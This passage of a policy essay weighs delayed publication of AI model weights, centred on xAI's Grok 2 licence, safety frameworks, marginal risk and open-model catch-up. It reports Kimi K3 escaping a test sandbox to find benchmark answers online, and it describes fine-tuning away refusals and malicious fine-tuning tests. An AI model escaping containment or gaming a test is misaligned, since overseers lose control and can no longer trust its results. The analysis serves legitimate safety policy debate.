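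Anthropic reported flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them. By 22 May, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75, according to Aspen Digital. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were labelled "fixed".

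That comparison makes the project look worse than it was. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, so much of the total was unchecked. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Still, both Anthropic's account and the maintainers' complaints point to a shortage of people to check and fix flaws, and a longer delay would help only if those people could keep up with the new findings.

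Glasswing at least included a plan for using the extra time. Musk's condition that the new Grok be mature and stable concerns xAI's product, not anyone's defences. A developer making the safety argument seriously would publish its test results early, name a date and tell defenders what to expect by then.

### Outside scrutiny and the spread of power

The reason to publish an old model has to come from what outsiders gain, since the commercial and safety arguments explain only why a developer can afford to publish it and why the developer should wait before doing so.

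One benefit of publishing the weights after a delay is that researchers can examine a system that has answered questions for a great many people. They can look for political slants, see which requests the model refuses and check its developer's claims. The model's age is not a drawback here, because researchers need the version that people actually used. Restricting access makes such checks harder. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support restrictions in some cases, concede that outsiders could not easily verify whether Mythos was as large an advance as Anthropic claimed.

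This kind of study, however, requires the published files to match the product. Grok-1's base model did not match it. The Grok 2 release is much better, but its exact version is uncertain, so researchers may not know how closely it matches what users saw in a particular month.

The results also come too late for those users. A developer could avoid the wait by giving selected researchers access to the weights while the model is in service, as Pilz and colleagues recommend. But the developer might then choose the researchers itself and could exclude critics, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

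The other gain is less concentrated power. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Customers of a hosted model depend on what those companies and agencies decide. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic analysis, according to Aspen Digital. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

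This is good evidence for having a capable model under one's own control, but weaker evidence for publishing old flagships. GLM-5.2 had come out only the month before, and an old model would have served Hugging Face only if it could do the same work. An old American model might still have some value as an alternative, because six of the seven best open models in early July were Chinese, by Aspen Digital's count. But under a successor rule, the developer keeps its newest model to itself. If Pilz and colleagues are right about the performance effect, the leading companies stay ahead even if they publish every model they replace.

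A delayed release can insure users against losing access altogether. The makers of KDE, a desktop interface, wanted this protection when they built their software on Qt, a code library owned by the company Trolltech. As Schoen and colleagues recount, an agreement allowed a foundation to release Qt under an open licence if Trolltech largely stopped developing it for more than a year. Contracts also required Trolltech and later owners to publish open versions within twelve months of any proprietary release. The owners generally published sooner than that, so KDE never had to rely on the guarantee. A business that builds on Grok could use similar protection, but it has only Musk's statement that xAI will publish, not a contract like the ones Qt's owners signed.

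## The case that old weights are too little openness

The release of Grok 2's weights did not satisfy many of the people who care most about open models. Some wanted a newer model, while others wanted freer terms or enough information to see how xAI had built Grok 2. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has urged Musk to open Grok fully.

When xAI published the weights in August 2025, Beebom named Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leading open models, all released that year by Chinese companies. Anyone choosing a model to download then had little reason to pick one from 2024.

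Users also complained about the model's size. In the Tildes thread *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*, one user wrote that "open-source" meant little when the hardware cost so much, and preferred a small model that runs on a laptop. A hosting firm could have solved this, but xAI's Hugging Face page lists no provider that runs Grok 2, although 92 users have asked for one. Earlier publication would not have helped this user much, since a newer Grok would hardly be easier to run at home.

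Another user in the thread compared the release to a company publishing its server software as an executable, which people can run but not easily read, and calling that open source. The comparison is a little harsh, because people can fine-tune weights far more easily than they can alter an executable. But it shows why Musk's use of the term annoyed programmers, and the licence annoyed them further.

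### The terms of the Grok 2 licence

xAI released the weights and architecture of Grok-1 under Apache 2.0. A company can sell a product built on Grok-1, or use it to train a competing model, and xAI cannot later change its mind. For Grok 2, xAI wrote its own licence. The table compares Apache 2.0 with the version of the Grok 2 licence that xAI (2025) dated 4 November.

| | Grok-1 (Apache 2.0) | Grok 2 (xAI Community License) |
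|---|---|---|
| Permission | Perpetual and irrevocable | Revocable, and ends at once if the user breaches the terms |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed if the user follows xAI's acceptable use policy |
| Training other general models | Allowed | Forbidden, except for fine-tuning xAI's own models |
| Suing over intellectual property | A patent suit over the work ends the user's patent licence | A patent or copyright suit over the model ends the whole licence |
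| Credit | Keep the licence and existing notices | Include the licence and a notice, and display "Powered by xAI" |

The word "revocable" probably matters most to a business. The licence sets no notice period and lists no grounds for revoking it. A user whose licence ends must stop using the model and delete every copy, including modified versions. xAI has no technical means of enforcing this. An anonymous user can ignore it, but a company with paying customers can't, so law-abiding users are the most exposed. By contrast, anyone who sends xAI feedback or ideas grants it a perpetual, irrevocable right to use them.

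#### Commercial use and the changing policy

The condition on commercial use seems mild, but it could change. The licence summarises it as complying with the law, not harming people or property, and respecting guardrails without misleading anyone. These were the headings of a short policy that xAI (2025) had in force from 2 January of that year. The licence links to the policy's web page without specifying a version, and xAI reserved the right to let its policies "evolve over time".

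The policy now carries the name SpaceXSI, and a much longer version took effect on 14 August 2026 (SpaceXSI, 2026). Users may no longer use the service or its outputs to develop machine-learning models, products or services that compete with the company, "whether directly or indirectly". A firm that started selling a writing assistant based on Grok 2 in 2025 might therefore have broken the terms a year later without changing anything.

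The firm would have a decent defence. The policy governs the company's "Service", which may not include a copy of Grok 2 on somebody else's computers. Parts of the policy also make no sense for such a copy, because they forbid copying, modifying and distributing the service's models, all of which the Grok 2 licence expressly permits. Still, the two documents do not settle whether the policy applies, and a firm would want to know that before it built a product.

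The terms are also a problem for researchers. The licence's opening grant ties only commercial use to the policy, but a later section requires every user to comply with it. Since at least January 2025, the policy has forbidden circumventing safeguards without xAI's official approval. Read literally, the terms might require an academic to get xAI's permission before fine-tuning Grok 2 to test how easily its refusals can be removed. This is a strange condition to put on a release whose benefits include outside scrutiny.

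#### Training on the outputs

The licence contradicts itself about how people may use the text Grok 2 produces. Section 2 forbids using the model, its derivatives or its outputs to train or improve any "foundational, large language, or general-purpose" AI model other than xAI's own. This rules out distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Yet under Section 4, the agreement "does not impose any restrictions or obligations with respect to any use" of outputs.

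A developer might have Grok 2 write 10,000 answers and train a small general chatbot on them. Section 2 of the license forbids this, but section 4 disclaims any such restriction. A court might decide that the specific ban prevails over the general disclaimer, or it might resolve the doubt against xAI, which wrote the license. A cautious developer would not want to risk a lawsuit, so the ban probably deters people even if it would fail in court.

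#### Lawsuits

The clause on lawsuits is broader than the one in the Apache licence. A user loses the licence by suing *anyone* over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright, or by voluntarily joining such a suit, unless the other side sued first. A newspaper that believes xAI trained Grok 2 on its articles would have to stop using the model if it sued. Few newspapers would mind losing Grok 2, but the same clause in the licence for a better model would give some of them a reason not to sue.

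#### Changes since August 2025

xAI seems to have altered little of substance between the release and November. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) described the licence as revocable, with the same demand for "Powered by xAI" credit, two days after the weights came out. The ZDNET article *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell* (2025) quotes the August ban on training other models, which made an exception for fine-tuning "Grok 2". In November this became "xAI Materials", and the agreement, formerly the Grok 2 Community License, took the company's name instead. xAI could now use it for Grok 3 with hardly any rewriting.

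One report suggests a larger change. Deep News' *Musk Announces Open-Sourcing of Grok AI Model* (2025), published the day after the release, reported that only companies with annual revenue below $1 million could use the model commercially without a separate licence. The ZDNET article, published two days later, lists its objections to the commercial terms but does not mention a revenue cap, and the November text has none. Either xAI removed the limit almost immediately or the report was wrong.

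With or without a cap, the licence does not meet the usual definition of open source. Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative, told ZDNET that no licence restricting the field of use can meet it. Other developers also add conditions, and Willison (2026) collects examples in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. One is Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, which requires credit from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Hardly any user of Kimi K2 will ever reach those thresholds, whereas xAI's restrictions apply to everyone who downloads Grok 2.

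### What xAI left out

Even under a better licence, people could not have reproduced xAI's Grok 2. The European Open Source AI Index found no research paper or preprint, no datasheet (a document describing a training dataset) and no account of the hardware architecture. It also notes that the model card contains only instructions for use. The base model, data and training code are missing too.

Grok-1 had a better licence but was not much better documented, since xAI left out its training data too, as VentureBeat noted in *Musk's Grok AI goes open source*. A researcher can measure a political slant in either Grok from the weights alone, but it is much harder to trace that slant to particular sources, or to a choice made in post-training, without the data.

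One of the Tildes users who complained about this also conceded that a company might get "sued into oblivion" for publishing exactly what its model had learned from. That is a fair reason to withhold the data, but not to withhold a description of it, which is all the Open Source Initiative asks for when a developer has no right to share the data. Maffulli named the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 2 and Molmo as models that qualify, so the standard can be met, although the institute is a non-profit with no chatbot business to protect.

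### The argument for current weights

The Grok 2 release would have been just as incomplete if xAI had published the same files on launch day. The objection to the delay itself is that people need open models that are good *now*. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement from 25 companies and other organisations dated 24 July and hosted by the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the general case for open weights.

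The signatories argue that open weights spare start-ups, universities and public bodies the cost of training their own models and of paying top prices for routine work. When many organisations can adapt and host a model, competition lowers prices. Customers who hold the weights control their own data and do not depend on one supplier. On security, they concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

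The arguments about competition and defence do require current models. A year-old flagship puts little pressure on the price of this year's, and it may be weaker than the model an attacker is using. But control over data doesn't depend on a model's age, and neither does protection from a supplier who withdraws a product. The signatories recommend keeping the strongest models for the hardest problems and running efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. An old flagship could do some of that everyday work, though a model that needs eight data-centre GPUs is poorly suited to it.

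Most of the signatories would profit from more open models. NVIDIA and Dell sell the hardware that runs them. Hugging Face distributes them, and Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection and Black Forest Labs make them. Perplexity and Replit, like many of the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund, build products on other companies' models and benefit when those models are cheap. Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and CrowdStrike also signed. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have less to gain financially, but both have long promoted open software.

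The arguments could still be right, but all this is a reason to want evidence for them, and the statement contains no figures on prices, competition or security. The signatories also ask for less than Delangue does. They want policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to pay for computing power and shared datasets. They do not call on any company to publish its flagship, so Microsoft could sign while selling access to OpenAI's closed models.

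The signatories disagree with xAI about distillation. They call it a widely used technique and distinguish it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, while xAI forbids it even with a model it has given away.

### Paying for the next model

Companies with closed flagships reply that revenue from the current model pays for the next one. Musk spoke openly about this pressure on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the Grok 2 release, when he told advertisers that xAI would place advertisements in Grok's answers. Deep News reports that he considered Grok already "the smartest" and said the next task was to work out "how to pay for those expensive GPUs". xAI had installed 200,000 GPUs in Memphis and was planning a second site for a million.

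If xAI had published Grok 4 that month, other firms could have offered it without the advertisements. That is a serious reason to keep a current flagship closed, even though some developers publish theirs within days and keep training new ones, but it doesn't establish how long the delay has to be.

The commercial argument is weakest as a defence of the terms on which xAI released Grok 2. The model was two versions behind, and a competitor looking for a model to distil would have picked a stronger one. Making the licence revocable brings in no money. xAI has a clearer commercial reason to keep its training data secret. Musk said in 2023 that curating the data is most of the work, and xAI may use similar methods for its newer models, so a full description could help competitors long after the old weights have lost their value.

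### Musk's criticism of OpenAI

Musk's attacks on OpenAI have made xAI's secrecy look worse. In February 2025 he bid $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controls OpenAI, saying OpenAI had to return to being an "open source, safety-focused force for good". The following week, xAI launched Grok 3 as a closed model. Tangermann, in *Hypocrite Elon Musk Is Criticizing OpenAI for Not Open Sourcing ChatGPT*, noted that xAI had published only Grok-1 and concluded that xAI was exactly the kind of company Musk accused OpenAI of becoming. Musk repeated the accusation at the Qatar Economic Forum in May, and Tech Newsday thought it sounded hollow once the Grok 2 licence appeared.

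The charge of hypocrisy is a weak answer to Musk's lawsuit. He argued in court that OpenAI had abandoned a charitable mission he had helped fund. xAI had not taken donations on those terms, and a person can consistently hold a charity to its founding purpose while running an ordinary business. xAI had also published the weights of a flagship model in 2024, when OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

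But besides accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise, Musk has treated openness as part of what made OpenAI a force for good, and xAI does poorly by that standard. OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in the same month that xAI published Grok 2, and it used Apache 2.0, the licence xAI had dropped. When Musk testified in April 2026, he said of the advanced Grok models only that xAI would open them at some point. xAI returned to Apache 2.0 that July, but only for the code of Grok Build, as Willison reported.

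Musk has since made his position harder to follow. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026 for about $60 billion. On 20 November, responding to a report that Cursor might drop its Chinese models under pressure from Congress, Musk wrote, "We aren't serving open source models." Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (2026) points out that Cursor offers Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, all open-weight models, and built its own Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Musk's claim is defensible if he meant "open source" in the strict sense, but Grok 2.5 was never open source in that sense either. Cursor was already serving models that were open source in the looser sense he used when he announced Grok 2.5.

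## The case that age does not make weights safe to publish

Someone who worries mainly about misuse has nearly the opposite complaint about xAI's plan, which is that xAI tied the publication date to the launch of Grok 3 and not to anything it had learned about what people could do with Grok 2. This critic doesn't mind that Grok 2 was out of date by August 2025.

Even after waiting a year, a developer cannot recall weights once they are published, stop people from removing the safeguards trained into them, or monitor their use as it did when it offered the model as a product. A developer that publishes weights based on age alone will therefore eventually publish any dangerous model it builds.

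### Safeguards after a download

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why the permanence of publishing weights matters. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for having escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off environment) to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin 2026: *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A company that learns this about a hosted model can restrict it the same day, but once the weights are out, it can only try to do better with the next model.

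A model's refusals are not secure, because they are learned in training and more training can undo them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives this as the main drawback of open weights, since it puts a model's cyber and biological abilities within reach of people the developer would have refused. A model that refuses to discuss explosives still has its knowledge of chemistry. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that malicious users could also enhance a model's harmful abilities. A developer therefore has to consider how other people could change the model, as well as how it behaves at release.

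Sometimes a model has few effective safeguards to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and carry out offensive operations, and its safeguards blocked neither.

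Companies that sell access to a flagship model usually rely on more than the model's refusals. xAI's (2025) Risk Management Framework is dated 20 August, three days before the company published Grok 2's weights. It describes several layers of protection, most of which depend on xAI running the model.

| Safeguard in xAI's framework | While xAI hosts the model | After someone downloads the weights |
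|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works unless a user gets around it | Still there, but further training can remove it |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | xAI writes it | The new holder writes it |
| Filters for biological and chemical weapons topics | Stop the conversation | Missing unless the new holder adds them |
| Revoking an abuser's account | Possible | There is no account |
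| Shutting the model down | Possible | Possible only for xAI's own copies |

The filters matter most for biology and chemistry. With help from outside specialists, xAI identified steps a weapon-maker would need to take, such as obtaining a listed pathogen or evading controls on equipment. Its filters scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal when they detect one. A Grok model that is safe with these filters may not be safe without them, and xAI can learn little about the difference by testing the whole product.

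Monitoring doesn't stop all misuse. Semafor also mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI to plan attacks, and most of the AI they use is closed. But a company that reads such a report can look for the militants' accounts and shut them down.

### What a twelve-month delay changes

A defender of delays might answer that old models are too weak to be dangerous. Figures from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, help show what is right and wrong about this.

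METR measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a developer keeps pace with this trend and publishes each flagship after a delay of *D* months, its newest model can handle tasks longer than those of the model it is publishing by a factor of

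2^(*D*/3.6)

For a twelve-month delay, the factor is 2^3.33, or about ten. The published model is therefore far behind the newest one, as the defender says, but next year's published model will be about ten times beyond this year's.

Suppose a company launches a new flagship every January, starting with one that can handle one-hour tasks.

| January | Time horizon of the new flagship | Time horizon of the model published that month |
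|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 hour | None yet |
| 2031 | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 2032 | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| 2033 | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |

Suppose also that a model becomes too dangerous to publish at a horizon of 50 hours, an invented figure, since nobody knows the real threshold. The company launches its first such model in January 2032 and publishes it a year later, in January 2033. With a two-year delay, it would publish the same model in January 2034. A fixed delay of any length postpones publication but does not prevent it.

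Delaying publication can still be useful, because the threshold depends on the world's defences as well as on the model, and people can use the extra time, or adaptation buffer, to improve those defences. If defences improved as fast as models did, the threshold would rise tenfold a year too, and a year-old model might never reach it. That would justify a fixed delay, but hospitals and water utilities would find it hard to improve their defences that quickly.

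By this formula, a successor rule achieves less when a company speeds up its releases. If xAI had to publish its previous model each time it released one of the monthly models that Musk announced in June 2026, *D* would be one month and the newest model's horizon would be only about 1.2 times that of the published one. The company would still be following its rule, but the delay would have almost no effect.

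#### How far to trust the tenfold figure

The doubling time has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the newest model's time horizon would be only 3.3 times that of a model published after a year's delay. Faster progress makes a year-old model look safer compared with the newest one, but it also means that year-old models pass any given threshold sooner.

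The measurements are rough, especially for long tasks. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, the top of the plausible range was 2.3 times the central estimate. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

Such errors affect the horizons more than the doubling time, and the tenfold figure depends only on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the yearly factor somewhere between 8 and 13. METR may also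 have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not rule out and that might matter more.

A tenfold increase in task length also may not add the same amount of difficulty at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without the usual assumption that it does. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The usual assumption held fairly well outside that range, so this is a bigger problem for comparisons among older, weaker models than for today's flagships.

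A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. It also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, models would reach a threshold in messy real-world work later than the table suggests, but the gap between a year-old model and the newest would also be less than tenfold.

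None of these metrics measures danger. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, which have some bearing on hacking but very little on biology, where a few good answers might matter more than days of unsupervised work. The tenfold figure is good evidence that AI advances a lot in a year, but it doesn't show whether Grok 3 is safe to publish.

### Marginal risk

The main reply to the safety argument is that withholding a model achieves little when people can already download an equally capable one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for judging open models by their *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Listing the harms someone could do with an open model does not establish its marginal risk, since the person might do them just as easily with a search engine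 or another model.

The framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Here they are for a simple worry, that criminals would use Grok 2 to write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords:

1. Specify the threat, including who the criminals are and what they want from the model.
2. Work out the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails by hand and with other models.
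3. Look at existing defences. Spam filters and two-step logins work much the same whoever wrote the email.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, for example by testing whether people fall for Grok 2's emails more often than for those of a model that is already public.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against whatever Grok 2 adds.
6. State the assumptions, such as that the criminals can rent the necessary hardware.

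Grok 2 probably added next to no marginal risk, since several newer and stronger open-weight models were available when xAI published it. But Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and they did not conclude that open models are safe in general. They also found that earlier studies had often disagreed because they covered different steps of the framework.

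A delay strengthens the marginal-risk reply because it gives other developers time to catch up. AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so after twelve months an open model would usually match even a flagship that had led the field.

The weakness of this reply is that every developer can make it by pointing to the others. Suppose the best open model solves 30% of the tasks in a hacking test. A company publishes one that solves 35% and says, truthfully, that it adds only five percentage points. A competitor then publishes one that solves 40% and says the same. After ten such releases the best open model solves 80%, and the total risk has risen a great deal even though the marginal risk of each release was small. To notice this, somebody has to compare each model with a fixed level as well as with the last release.

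This objection applies more strongly to companies that publish the best open models than to a company that publishes an old flagship. If the old flagship is worse at everything than some model people can already download, publishing it does not raise the baseline that the next developer will use. Grok 2 was very likely in this position. But publishing an old flagship could raise the baseline if no open model matches it in some dangerous skill.

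A developer that uses marginal risk to justify publishing an old model therefore has to compare it, skill by skill, with the models available at the time. A promise to publish on a set date does not include this test.

### Publishing after a test

OpenAI ran such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used a method called malicious fine-tuning.

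They used it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, contests in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then compared the altered models with closed and open models on OpenAI's tests for severe risks.

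According to the model card, one of OpenAI's two questions was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the level the company calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. This question concerns absolute risk, because the answer doesn't depend on what other companies have published. Even after training with OpenAI's own tools, the altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached that level.

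OpenAI's other question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would substantially advance what people could do with open models. It asked this only for biology. It ran its biology tests on other open models, and on most of the tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may have slightly raised the biological abilities of open models. They write that the results contributed to the decision to publish.

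By asking both questions, OpenAI largely avoided the problem with marginal risk. A company that asks only the second can publish ever more dangerous models as long as its competitors do too. Asking the first prevents this, because a model that fails it should stay private even if a competitor has published something just as dangerous. The attacker in the study was also strong, since few criminals have OpenAI's staff or computers.

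The test still has gaps. OpenAI wanted to publish the weights, and it also chose the thresholds, ran the study and made the decision. The result applies only to the training methods of mid-2025, but the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and somebody may find a better way to improve the model in 2028. So a cautious developer would want the altered model to fall well short of the threshold, and the comparison with o3 gives some idea of the margin.

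Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot launched the model in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of the removal frank, and unusual for a launch announcement.

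Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and brought its score below that of a model people could already get. They don't seem to have hurt its programming much, as the released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Cutting the training material may also protect better than refusals, because the model never learns some of what an attacker wants. Someone determined could still try to teach it the missing skills.

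Moonshot did well by the marginal standard. In absolute terms, though, the model it launched in July solved 33.3% of the tasks and the one it launched in October solved 81%. The newer model kept more than four fifths of the improvement it would have made without the cuts. Moonshot could justify 81% because DeepSeek's model scored 85.7%, and the next company can now point to both scores. This is the same upward drift as in the imaginary hacking test, but it happened with real models in about three months.

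A test need not take long. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that AISI and CAISI examined the model after it went on sale but before its weights were published. Moonshot had left only eleven days between launch and the planned publication of the weights. That was enough time for two governments to make a preliminary assessment, but hardly enough for Moonshot to change much in response. A twelve-month delay allows a far more thorough examination, if the developer arranges one.

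Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", according to Semafor, but suggested that all powerful models should undergo safety tests. Publishing the weights raises the standard a model has to meet, because the developer can't recall them afterwards.

### xAI's framework and Grok 2

xAI has a safety policy too, but neither the August 2025 framework nor the versions of December 2025 and June 2026 contain a rule about publishing weights.

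In its first draft of the policy, dated 20 February, xAI (2025) expected the policy to apply only to future models "not currently in development". This excluded Grok 2, which had been on sale for six months. xAI planned to release an updated version of the policy within three months, but it took six.

The August version had no such exemption, and xAI described it as covering the "development, deployment, and release" of models such as Grok. xAI could have applied it to Grok 2's weights three days later, but its thresholds make sense mainly for a hosted product. xAI wanted a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deploying it. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals that keep this number low, so a good score would be weak evidence that the weights were safe to publish. For hacking, xAI relied on refusals alone because outside testers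 had found its models less capable than a human professional. The testers' finding is a better reason for publishing, because it concerns what the model can do, but it would hold only until xAI's models improved.

xAI did not include a safety evaluation with Grok 2's weights. The company had only just begun to publish safety test results for any model. According to the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, its first model card, in the fuller sense of a report on a model's testing, came out with the August framework. xAI may have tested Grok 2 privately. Given how far it had fallen behind other open models, the release was probably harmless anyway, but outsiders have to work that out for themselves.

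The same critique notes that xAI released a model that missed one of the framework's thresholds. The framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was for coding rather than general use and that its dangerous abilities were weaker than Grok 4's.

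Those may be fair points about a coding tool that xAI hosts. But as a general standard, the comparison with Grok 4 would excuse nearly every superseded model, since an old flagship is nearly always weaker than the new one. Grok 4 also ran behind xAI's filters, which a downloaded model would not.

The version that xAI (2025) updated on 30 December, partly to comply with a new Californian law, added details about protecting weights from theft, including encryption and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. xAI also guards against large-scale distillation, which it says can reproduce advanced abilities cheaply. A company can protect a model's weights and publish them later without contradicting itself, but if it considers their theft dangerous, it should explain why they are harmless by the time it publishes them.

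The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 comes closest to requiring tests before weights are published. xAI (2026) makes evaluation "a precondition for release of our models for public use" and promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable. Read naturally, this covers publishing the weights of Grok 3. xAI also plans to watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, which it could do for a downloaded model as well as a hosted one. But its emergency remedies are still to revoke accounts and shut the system down, and it does not commit to testing what an attacker could make of the weights, as OpenAI did.

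xAI's view of the danger had changed by then. In August 2025 it had considered its models less capable than a professional hacker. By June 2026 it was treating cyberattacks as a core risk, and it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Grok 3 dates from before this change. If xAI applied a twelve-month delay to its later models, those it was selling when it wrote that warning would be due for publication by the middle of 2027.

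## How soon open-weight models match a closed flagship

Releasing the weights of the Grok models that xAI was selling in June 2026 would add little danger in the summer of 2027 if people could already download equally good models by then. That depends on the catch-up lag, the time open-weight models take to reach a closed model's level. Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

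### Months and points

No single test covers everything a model can do, so researchers first combine many tests into one score. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, borrows a method from exam research. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

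*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Epoch AI uses a similar statistical method for its index, the ECI.

When every model is scored on one scale, the gap between open and closed models can be measured in months or in points. The horizontal gap is the number of months since closed models first reached the best open model's current score. The vertical gap is the number of points by which the best closed model now leads the best open one.

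Moonshot published the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in the table that Epoch AI published that May. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old when Kimi K2.6 came out, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on sale since March, scored 157.7. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro and, judging by its similar score to Gemini 3 Pro, about five months behind the closed models.

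On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

A release delay is also measured in months, so it compares most directly with the horizontal gap, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. That gap keeps growing until a better open model comes out. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a public closed model first matched its score to when its weights were released. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared,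 so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The best open model's lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. An estimate made on a release day therefore measures the lag at a low point.

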